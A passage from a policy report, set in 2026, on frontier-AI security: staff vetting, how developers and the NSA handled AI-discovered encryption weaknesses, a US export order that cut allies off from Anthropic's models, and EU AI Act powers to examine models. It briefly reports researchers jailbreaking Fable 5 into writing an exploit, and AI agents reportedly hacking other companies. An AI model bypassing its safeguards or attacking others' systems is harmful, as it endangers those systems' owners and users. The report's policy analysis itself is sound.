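Vetting also makes recruiting harder. Good researchers can choose among employers, and many will not want an investigator asking about their medical history or foreign friends. Gekker and colleagues, who favour more vetting, accept that overly strict rules can put off top talent. Developers could limit deep checks to the few people who can reach the weights, and pay them more for the intrusion.

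Excluding foreign staff may do the most damage. Full US clearances are generally open only to citizens, but American AI companies employ many researchers from abroad. A rule based on nationality would remove many honest people and miss any American who spies for money. Some of those excluded would take their knowledge to a competitor overseas. Anthropic experienced a limited version of this in June, when the export control directive barred its foreign employees from two of its models. Officials reply that a foreign government can threaten an employee's relatives at home, which is a real danger even if the employee is loyal. The lighter check for intelligence links addresses this risk more precisely than a ban, because it is based on each person's situation.

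A developer that accepts the NSA's help with security would show the agency where its defences are weak, while the agency also decides whether the developer's models count as covered. The Straits Times carried a Reuters report that the NSA was considering mandatory clearances for sensitive cryptography work and a first look at major findings. A company that already depends on the NSA for protection would find such demands harder to refuse. Information held by the government isn't always safe, either. In November Nextgov/FCW reported that hackers had got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

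The usual reply is that foreign spies may already be inside, and a developer can't negotiate terms with them as it can with the NSA. The developer could insist that the officers who help with security have no part in judging or buying its models, and that they use what they learn only for protection. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a joint government-industry board could carry out independent audits, which would give a company somewhere to complain if officials broke those terms.

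Participation is voluntary, so some developers may decline. If several developers have models of similar ability, a thief only needs to steal from the one with the weakest security. This strengthens Belfield's point that strict security depends on the government requiring it of every developer and helping them achieve it. Otherwise, companies that invest in strong security will still lose much of their lead when someone steals a competitor's model.

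## Handling discoveries that endanger security

AI models that are good at mathematics and programming can discover flaws in the software that hospitals and banks use, or in the encryption that protects messages and payments. A thief who gets into a frontier developer's network may find these discoveries as well as model weights. Whoever learns of a flaw first can exploit it or repair it, so the developer has to decide quickly whom to tell. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this decision in 2026, when their researchers used unreleased models to find weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet.

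### From discovery to publication

The developer should start by restricting the finding to the few people who need it. The restriction has to cover the model's working notes and session logs, because anyone who reads them can repeat the work. If the group is too small, however, nobody in it may be able to tell whether the finding is right. The developer also has to stop its other models from rediscovering the flaw for a customer. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they were adding safeguards of this kind to their commercial and internal models. These safeguards may also make a model refuse to help honest researchers who are testing the same encryption.

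The developer then tells the government, ideally through a contact arranged in advance. A signed agreement can name that person and a deputy, and set up a secure channel to them. Among US agencies, the NSA knows the most about encryption, CISA works with the companies that run critical infrastructure, and NIST sets the civilian encryption standards. If the developer tells the NSA and a civilian agency on the same day, neither can easily suppress the report. For an ordinary software flaw, the people who maintain the software should find out no later than the government does, because they have to write the fix.

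Company and government experts next confirm that the problem is real and judge together how urgent it is. Confirming it can be hard. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can check a complete attack by running it, but a subtle improvement on a known attack takes more work to check. A computer-checked proof helps only if it proves the right theorem, and it often takes a human expert to tell whether it does. To judge urgency, the experts need information from both sides. The company knows how much computing its model needed, which suggests how soon a rival could make the same discovery. The government may know whether a foreign service is already using the flaw.

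A weakness in encryption can be urgent even if a practical attack is years away, because spies can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Suppose information must stay secret for S years, replacing the encryption will take R years, and a practical attack is A years away. The replacement is already late if S + R exceeds A. For example, if a ministry's messages must stay secret for 10 years and the replacement takes 3, the last message sent under the old encryption needs protection until year 13. If the attack arrives in year 8, spies who recorded that message can read it five years too early.

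The people who can fix a security weakness need a warning before everyone else. With a software flaw, there is usually one maintainer to tell, and security researchers commonly allow about 90 days for a repair before they publish, or less if criminals are already using the flaw. But fixing a weakness in encryption requires changes by browser makers, cloud companies, banks and standards bodies, and each organisation briefed early could leak the details.

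Finally, the developer publishes whatever is safe. In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers described two cryptographic weaknesses they had found with Mythos Preview. They could publish them because, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the findings did not affect any system in use. When a finding does affect a system in use, the developer can publish the advice and withhold the method. It can also seal a full report and publish the report's checksum, which reveals nothing about the contents but lets the company prove later what it knew on that date.

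### Two ways to give defenders a head start

In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). By then the US government and Anthropic had each started an arrangement to help defenders find flaws before attackers did.

The June 2026 executive order provides for a clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, to coordinate scanning software for flaws, confirming that the flaws are real, and getting them fixed. Confirmation may be the most useful of these. Suppose an AI model sends a volunteer software project 1,000 suspected flaws, of which 300 are real, and each takes two hours to check. The volunteers would spend 1,400 hours on false alarms. A clearinghouse could do that checking for them and merge duplicate reports from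 different companies.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warned companies about the legal risks of joining the clearinghouse. A court might order a participant to hand over its records of flaws, and the clearinghouse's procedures might conflict with existing rules for reporting them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 may protect companies from lawsuits and antitrust claims, but only for the kinds of information it covers. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a valuable target for spies. The firm wrote in June, before the clearinghouse had results to assess. A good record of its work would show how many reports it confirmed, how many flaws maintainers repaired, and how long each repair took.

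In Project Glasswing, Anthropic shares a model instead of the model's findings. In April 2026 it gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, which was not available to the public, so that they could secure their own software. They had about two months to do this before Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on 9 June.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed public evidence and found that the Mythos model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Defenders mostly need help finding flaws, though a model that can exploit them also helps defenders decide which to fix first. The best measure of the programme itself would be how many serious flaws its members repaired before comparable models became widely available.

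OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). This lets more people benefit from the model's other abilities than withholding it completely would, but it relies on safeguards that outsiders may be able to break.

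Both kinds of head start favour organisations that already have security staff. A large bank can start using a new model within days, while a small hospital waits for its suppliers to send fixes. To address this, the executive order directed CISA to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity services, including covered frontier models.

### The encryption case of 2026

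On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

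The account of earlier events, including the private warnings to the NSA and CAISI in the summer, relies on unnamed sources. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

On 2 December, the NSA publicly advised the owners of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. These machines could solve certain mathematical problems much faster than ordinary computers. The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The move was already government policy, and in June President Trump had signed a separate executive order to speed it up.

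On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement. After consulting the companies, they judged that recent AI advances did "not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned. ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that eight companies, including Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the advice to upgrade.

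Many readers struggled to reconcile an urgent instruction with the assurance that there was no immediate threat. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still thought businesses should upgrade quickly. The two messages are compatible, because secrets that spies record today may need protection for many years. Officials could have prevented some of the confusion by explaining this plainly and giving ordinary businesses a date to work towards. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA wrote its detailed guidance mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors.

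Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the NSA had briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and "valid" but said it posed no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI said the findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and promised to move their systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

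#### The reported pause

The most disputed part of the case is whether the NSA asked the companies to stop their research. The fullest account is a Reuters story published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. They also said the agency might make companies limit their customers' ability to look for weaknesses, in addition to requiring security clearances and a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

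| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Companies start warning the NSA and CAISI | Unnamed sources for the date and the agencies; Anthropic and OpenAI confirm that they told the government |
| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google's cryptography research comes to a standstill | Unnamed sources |
| 2 December | The NSA advises an upgrade; three government bodies issue a joint statement | Published texts |
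| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI describe the discoveries | Published text |
| 6 December | Reuters reports the NSA's proposed rules | Unnamed sources |
| 8 December | The NSA denies slowing technology | The agency's own statement |

The New York Times and Axios also reported a request to pause, so it probably happened. However, the outlets may share some sources, and they differ on whether the companies complied. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all of them had, while Reuters' sources said all three had. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field, which supports a government role but doesn't confirm a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause in their joint statement, though they repeated an argument against slowing legitimate research.

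On 8 December, the NSA denied that it was slowing technology. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) presented this denial as the agency's answer to the reports of a pause. But DiMolfetta pointed out that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their work on encryption, so the denial and the reports could both be accurate.

### Whether to slow the research

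VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. The fear is reasonable because developers are still years away from being able to keep out the most capable states. A stolen finding would be useful immediately, but replacing the encryption in every bank terminal and power station will take years. A company can avoid the risk of having such research stolen by not doing it.

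Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, wants discoveries disclosed carefully but does not want research to slow down. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, welcomes closer coordination between AI companies, security agencies and cryptographers, and accepts that officials may need time to assess a discovery before anyone publishes it. But people trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If honest researchers stop trying, users learn about a weakness only when an attacker exploits it. Goldwasser adds that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses, but many people without that interest make the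 same argument. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts thought research controls would harm national security.

Each position depends on how soon a rival would make the same discovery without stealing it. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also applies to cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the American lead. If the discovery needed unreleased models and enormous computing power, a rival may be much further behind, and stealing the discovery would then be its quickest way to get it.

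The government and the companies could also treat research that finds a weakness differently from research that refines the attack. Defenders benefit most from learning that a method is weak, because they then know to replace it. Once they are replacing it, work to make the attack more efficient helps them much less, though it still shows how urgent the replacement is. A pause on that later work, with an end date, would be easier to justify than a halt to the whole field. The Times reported that the NSA wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a summary by Digg. This could be a compromise if the team included outside cryptographers. Requiring US clearances would exclude many of the best ones, and Reuters reported that some foreign researchers might lose access to their own work.

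The case for keeping secret the method behind such a discovery is strong, since it would help attackers at once and most defenders don't need it to upgrade. Hiding which systems are affected is harder to justify. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to work out which systems were affected from the NSA's guidance and from hints by people who had been briefed. Cloudflare's chief executive publicly advised people to assume that the two main families of current web encryption were at risk. Foreign intelligence services can read the same clues, so official silence may do more to keep information from hospitals and small companies than from a capable adversary.

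Soghoian, an independent security expert, worries that a vague warning will push organisations into a rushed upgrade that takes important systems offline. In its statement of 3 December, NIST urged an aggressive move to the new encryption but did not name the weak algorithms. It also promised a new timetable for retiring older methods. That timetable may help ordinary organisations more than any technical detail, because they can plan and budget around it.

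### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

A weakness in widely used encryption helps the NSA spy on foreign targets as long as they keep using that encryption, but it endangers the American systems that the agency also has to protect. When a developer reports such a weakness to the NSA, the agency gains both a possible means of spying and a duty to warn. A right to see every new finding first would worsen this conflict of interest, especially if the agency could also tell companies when to stop looking for weaknesses.

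No public evidence shows that the NSA delayed the December warning so it could spy. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. There is also good reason to involve the agency, since few other public bodies have enough cryptographers to judge such findings. Still, outsiders can't check how it weighed its two jobs. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses, and that many cryptographers distrust the agency.

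The government already has a procedure for such choices, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. Soghoian thinks "the scales are tilted" in this process. The NSA also provides the secretariat under the process's 2017 charter. In the encryption case, unlike in the usual case, the companies already know the secret, so the NSA cannot keep it without their cooperation. That gives developers some power to insist on better terms.

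AI developers could ask for a fixed date by which the government must warn the public, with any extension decided outside the NSA and explained in writing. The National Cyber Director would be a better choice to make that decision than the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, who leads the White House task force on advanced AI but also oversees the spy agencies. CISA and NIST should get the full finding at the same time as the NSA, along with a few independent cryptographers who have no stake in the NSA's spying. The NSA staff who assess a company's report could work separately from those who break foreign codes, and keep a record of anyone else who sees it.

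Soghoian wants NIST to speak for the government on encryption, and wants cryptographers to get briefings they are free to discuss. NIST is a sensible choice because civilian users already follow its standards, though it would need more experts of its own to avoid simply repeating the NSA's judgement. Full freedom to discuss the briefings would defeat their purpose while the attack method is still dangerous. The cryptographers could instead publish a joint opinion on whether the official advice matches the evidence they saw, and release their reasons once most users have upgraded.

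## Sharing models with allied governments

The NSA briefed Britain on the encryption weaknesses, and British officials had early access to Mythos Preview through UK AISI. Most allies get less information and access. The leading AI developers are American, so the Polish or Japanese defence ministry can use their newest models only if the company agrees and the US government doesn't object. In June 2026 the US government objected, and allied governments lost access to two of Anthropic's models without warning.

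### How an ally gets a new model

A memorandum of understanding is often the first step. Britain signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI that July and Google DeepMind that December. They describe shared plans, such as using AI in public services and doing security research with UK AISI, and are not legally binding. A memorandum gives officials a contact at the company and a reason to meet, but doesn't entitle them to any particular model.

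In return for access to a model, a government with its own testing institute can offer expert testing that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. Anthropic noted that UK AISI tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and no other route gives an ally access so early. But the institute receives the model only for testing, so a ministry that wants to use it for daily work needs a separate agreement. Few countries have enough skilled testers to interest a developer.

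An ally can also buy access to a model through a cloud company. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency agreed to buy Google's isolated cloud, which can run Gemini, for an alliance training and analysis centre. Using a model on an ordinary public cloud is easier but gives the ally less control. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June, customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft also lost access.

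AI companies can use briefings to bring allied governments into programmes for restricted models. In April 2026 OpenAI began briefing the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) on GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with fewer limits on security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, the aim was to vet these governments and sign them up. Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers. By July OpenAI had made similar arrangements with several countries outside the Five Eyes.

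In the last route, the developer runs a programme in consultation with the US government. On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend Project Glasswing, which then had about 50 partners, to roughly 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new member had to meet the company's security requirements first, and for most of them a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the Financial Times, names 14 of the countries, including Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea.

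Anthropic chose these members for the importance of their software, so a country could be on the list because one of its power companies or chipmakers was a member, even if its defence ministry had no access. This approach makes sense for fixing software, since the people who maintain it can repair it fastest, but it does little for a government that wants to use the model itself.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for access to Anthropic's Mythos 5. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reported the 10 September announcement that ENISA had received the model and was testing it. American organisations had regained access to the model 76 days earlier. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

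### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

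The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Anthropic could no longer give any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The definition of a foreign national excludes people who live lawfully in the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, but it includes foreign organisations, and therefore every allied ministry.

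According to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Misjudging even a few would have broken a law that carries criminal penalties, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its older models kept working. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview also kept working for some early testers, including Cisco and the security firm Dragos, but that ENISA was cut off.

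On 26 June, Commerce eased the order for Mythos only, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use the model again. The letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also allowed foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic to use it. For the next few days, a French engineer at one of those companies could therefore use Mythos, while the French government still could not.

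Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Mythos did not return for everyone, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic was still working with the government to restore it to other partners, including those abroad.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also tested whether eight other models could write the same exploit demonstration, and all of them could, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, from China's Moonshot AI. If those tests are right, the order denied allies a capability that China already had. The government has not published its own evidence, and it may have worried less about this jailbreak than about what a better one would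 release.

#### What Washington kept

According to a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

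"Circumstances" is vague, and Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of Anthropic's commitments are also secret, so an allied government that relies on Mythos can't tell how close the company is to breaching them.

Anthropic offered the US government more than the letter required. It promised early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, a large amount of computing power for government research, and its threat reports before publication. It did not promise allied governments the same, though it hoped the arrangement might become a template for coordination between countries.

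#### Whether answering a question is an export

The order's legal basis is uncertain. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order also applied to Danes and Canadians. It also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented.

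Under export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if the technology is "released." Fable's users read its answers to their questions but never see its weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the Commerce Department decided in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The rules also exempt compiled software, even though an engineer can reverse-engineer the original code from it. That exemption weakens an argument Commerce could make, that using a model amounts to a release because a rival can copy much of the model by distillation.

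Rozenshtein (2026) was more willing to accept the government's authority in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calling it plausible but finding the facts murky. Rozenshtein has also suggested that a single answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That theory would support limits on particular answers better than a ban on a whole model. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have removed the need for a ruling.

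Allies would probably gain little from a ruling anyway. The argument about "release" concerns foreigners inside the United States, so it wouldn't cover a ministry in Berlin. If the Commerce Department lost in court, Congress could change the law. The legal doubts also apply only to a model's answers. Sending its weights abroad is almost certainly an export, so an ally that wants its own copy of a model would be more likely to need US permission.

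### What the episode showed about dependence

The immediate damage to allied defence was probably small. The two models were three days old, so no ministry could have built much on them. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models were still available. On 1 July a European Commission spokesman said the EU could use GPT-5.5-Cyber while it negotiated for Mythos.

The precedent is more serious because being an ally did not protect governments from losing access, and who regained it first depended heavily on being American. Allied governments also had no part in the decision. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that European leaders met President Trump and AI executives, including Amodei, at the G7 summit in Evian while the order was in force, but they did not discuss the order and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

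The same thing could happen to a model that allies have used for a year. The Pentagon, with its own engineers and many suppliers, needed more than six months to move off Claude. An ally whose intelligence analysts depended on one American model would barely have begun such a move in 18 days, let alone in 90 minutes.

### Washington's case and the allies' case

American officials see the most capable models as strategic technology. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared them to nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, since the models also have civilian uses such as repairing hospital software, but a model that can break into well-defended networks does resemble a weapon in some ways. The United States requires licences for exports of fighter aircraft and missiles even to its closest allies, who accept this as normal. Every foreign user also adds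 a possible source of leaks. Chinese companies have bought access to American models through resellers, and some of them may be in friendly countries.

Washington also wants allies to do more for themselves. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* quotes Trump saying that the United States is "leading everybody by a lot" and that Europe is "losing their way entrepreneurially". He also criticised Britain for leaving North Sea energy untapped. The criticism has some merit, because a country that builds data centres, trains engineers and produces cheap power has more to offer in a partnership and can recover faster if its access is cut off. But the EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals, so allies were already contributing to the American AI industry while Washington kept its best models from them.

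Allies reply that they need predictable access in order to plan. A defence ministry that adopts a model retrains its staff and retires its old software, and it can't reverse either in a day. If access can vanish overnight, the ministry has to keep the old system running too, which uses up much of the expected savings. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch". The Pentagon had a similar fear about Anthropic, but the no-disable rule protects only American agencies, and only from companies and adversaries. Allies have no similar protection from the American government.

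The comparison with fighter aircraft also supports the allies' case. An air force that buys American jets needs a licence, follows a known procedure and then has the jets in its possession. Washington can withhold spare parts and software updates, which makes the jets less usable over months, but it can't suddenly take them away. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for something similar when he told Axios that trusted partners should be "included in the process" instead of having controls imposed on them.

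Washington has good reason to control who gets these models, but that doesn't justify doing so without warning. It could keep the power to stop an export and still publish the grounds for using it, give allied governments notice, and exempt those that meet an agreed security standard. The present approach has a drawback for the United States too. RUSI warns that it will push countries towards Chinese open-weight models. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

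### Insuring against lost access

An ally that uses American models can prepare for losing them in several ways, and most of them cost something in capability.

| Option | Cost in capability | Insures against | Does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assurances | None | Sudden decisions by the company | An order from Washington |
| A locally hosted copy | Small at first, then growing if updates stop | Anyone switching the model off from outside | A long cut-off |
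| A second American supplier | Small, if its model is about as good | The failure or refusal of one company | An order covering every American model |
| An open-weight model | Roughly three to seven months | Later withdrawal by any company or government | Hidden faults, or developers who stop publishing weights |
| A national model | Uncertain, probably the largest | Refusal by every foreign supplier | A shortage of foreign chips |

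**Written assurances** are the cheapest option. After the American tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised Europeans that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend cloud services there. This helps, but a lawsuit takes months, and Microsoft would probably have to obey the order in the meantime. Although a company can't promise to break its own country's law, it can promise to tell the customer at once, supply a named substitute model, help with the move and stop charging. Spencer Fane recommends such terms to businesses because ordinary contracts cover a brief technical fault or a permanent loss of service, but not an 18-day suspension by a government.

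The US Commerce Department could give allied governments a stronger assurance by issuing a standing licence for named agencies, with a minimum notice period before withdrawal. A later administration could cancel the licence, but it would have to do so openly.

**A locally hosted copy** keeps running whatever the US government decides. The ally needs its own secure data centre, the developer's consent and probably an export licence, and it must protect the weights from theft. The copy also becomes outdated. If a developer releases a better model every 93 days, as Google did with Gemini in early 2026, an 18-day cut-off leaves the ally about a fifth of a release behind, and a year-long one leaves it almost four releases behind. Local hosting therefore protects an ally well in a short dispute and gives it time to arrange an alternative in a long one.

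A second American supplier helped the EU in June, but it helps much less when the US government is the one cutting off access. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of failing an ally in a given year for reasons of its own, and there is a separate 2% chance that Washington cuts off every American model. With one supplier, the ally's risk of having no model at some point in the year is 6.9%. With two, it falls to 2.2%. More American suppliers would barely reduce it further, because the 2% chance of a government cutoff would remain. The risk of losing two suppliers at once is real, since Washington's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers came within two weeks of its order to Anthropic.

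**Open-weight models** remove that remaining risk. Once an ally has downloaded the weights, no company or government can take them back, and American export rules largely exempt published software. But an ally that relies on these models gets new capabilities later. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

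These delays come on top of the time an agency needs to install any model. GenAI.mil took 56 days to install Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the same pace, and with a new frontier model every 93 days, staff would be on average 0.6 releases behind with a closed model, 1.6 with the Chinese open-weight model and 2.5 with the American one. This lag hardly matters for translating or summarising documents, but it matters a lot for defending a network against an attacker who has the newest model. A NATO member would also have to be very sure of its tests before putting a Chinese model on a secret network, since the model could have a hidden fault from training that appears only in rare conditions.

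**A national model** gives a country the most independence but costs the most. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans to design what it calls Britain's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", and that the European Commission has proposed more support for European computing infrastructure and open-source tools. Neither effort has yet produced a model comparable to the American ones. Training at the frontier may soon cost more than most defence budgets, which is why Belfield proposed that allies build models jointly with the United States. A national model also runs on chips that are mostly American designs, and the export laws that stopped Fable apply to chips too.

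A smaller national project can still be worthwhile. A country could take an open-weight model, train it further on its own language and military documents, and keep a team that understands how the model works. This experience would also make the team better at testing American models and judging whether a substitute is good enough.

It makes sense for most allies to use the best American model for everyday work and keep an open-weight model installed for the few tasks that can't be interrupted. Staff should use the fallback regularly, for example one day a month. Larger allies can add a local copy of the American model. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments have reached a similar conclusion and will use American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere sells one of the alternatives, but the same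 reasoning applies to a buyer with no stake in the company.

### The EU's legal right to examine models

The European Union's market is large enough that it can make access to models a condition of selling there. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly severe powers. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require changes or, in the extreme case, order the company to withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

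The European Commission can demand much more access than most invited testers get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to ask for source code, model weights, the systems that host the model, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off any logging that would show what the testers did. But it must specify what access it wants and by when, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. A company facing a fine gets at least 21 days to reply in writing to the preliminary findings.

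This is a much more predictable use of state power than the June directive, because the grounds, procedure and penalties are public and a company can plan for them. The Commission can also act quickly, by blocking a model through an interim measure if it sees an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the company broke the rules.

However, the Act lets Europe examine models without giving it a right to use them. The AI Office could demand access to Mythos 5 to find out whether it is dangerous, but European network defenders would still need Anthropic's agreement to use it. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. A company could avoid the AI Office's power to demand access by keeping a model out of Europe. It is unclear whether the Commission has a right to test a model before release. The definition of a general-purpose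 model reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, though developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models.

European and American law could also conflict. If the AI Office had demanded access to Fable 5 in mid-June, Anthropic could have complied only by breaking the American order. It would have had to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties, and would probably have chosen the fine.

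The AI Office has started gently. The European Commission calls technical talks with companies its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had hacked other companies. It also noted that lawyers disputed how far the AI Act reaches. The office has few people who can evaluate a frontier model, and Christoph cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030.

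Access by invitation is faster and often more useful. UK AISI has no power to fine anyone, and it was attacking Fable's safeguards before the public had heard of the model. One reason, RUSI suggests, is that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator. A company that shows a regulator its worst problem may be penalised instead of getting help to fix it. The weakness of access by invitation is that the developer or a government can end it.

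The EU could try to get the benefits of both by separating the staff who test models with a company from those who decide on fines. It already has something like this in ENISA, which defends networks and doesn't enforce the AI Act. ENISA got Mythos 5 through negotiation, less than six weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect. Those powers may have made Anthropic more willing to agree, but the Commission's spokesman credited only "constructive engagement".

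## Checking that the arrangement works and stays accountable

Officials often describe their work with AI developers by citing figures such as the 1.7 million users of GenAI.mil or the eight companies with agreements for classified networks. These figures measure activity, but an auditor, a legislator or an allied minister needs to know whether staff have current models that work, and whether anyone outside the programme could discover that an agency was misusing them.

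### Five measures

Five measures would cover most of what an outsider needs to know. Each depends on records that an agency should already be keeping.

| Measure | Evidence an auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Integration lag on each network | The public release date of each model, the date staff could use it, and the exact version |
| Share of important tasks with a tested second supplier | A list of the tasks, the date staff last did each one with the second model, and who hosts both models |
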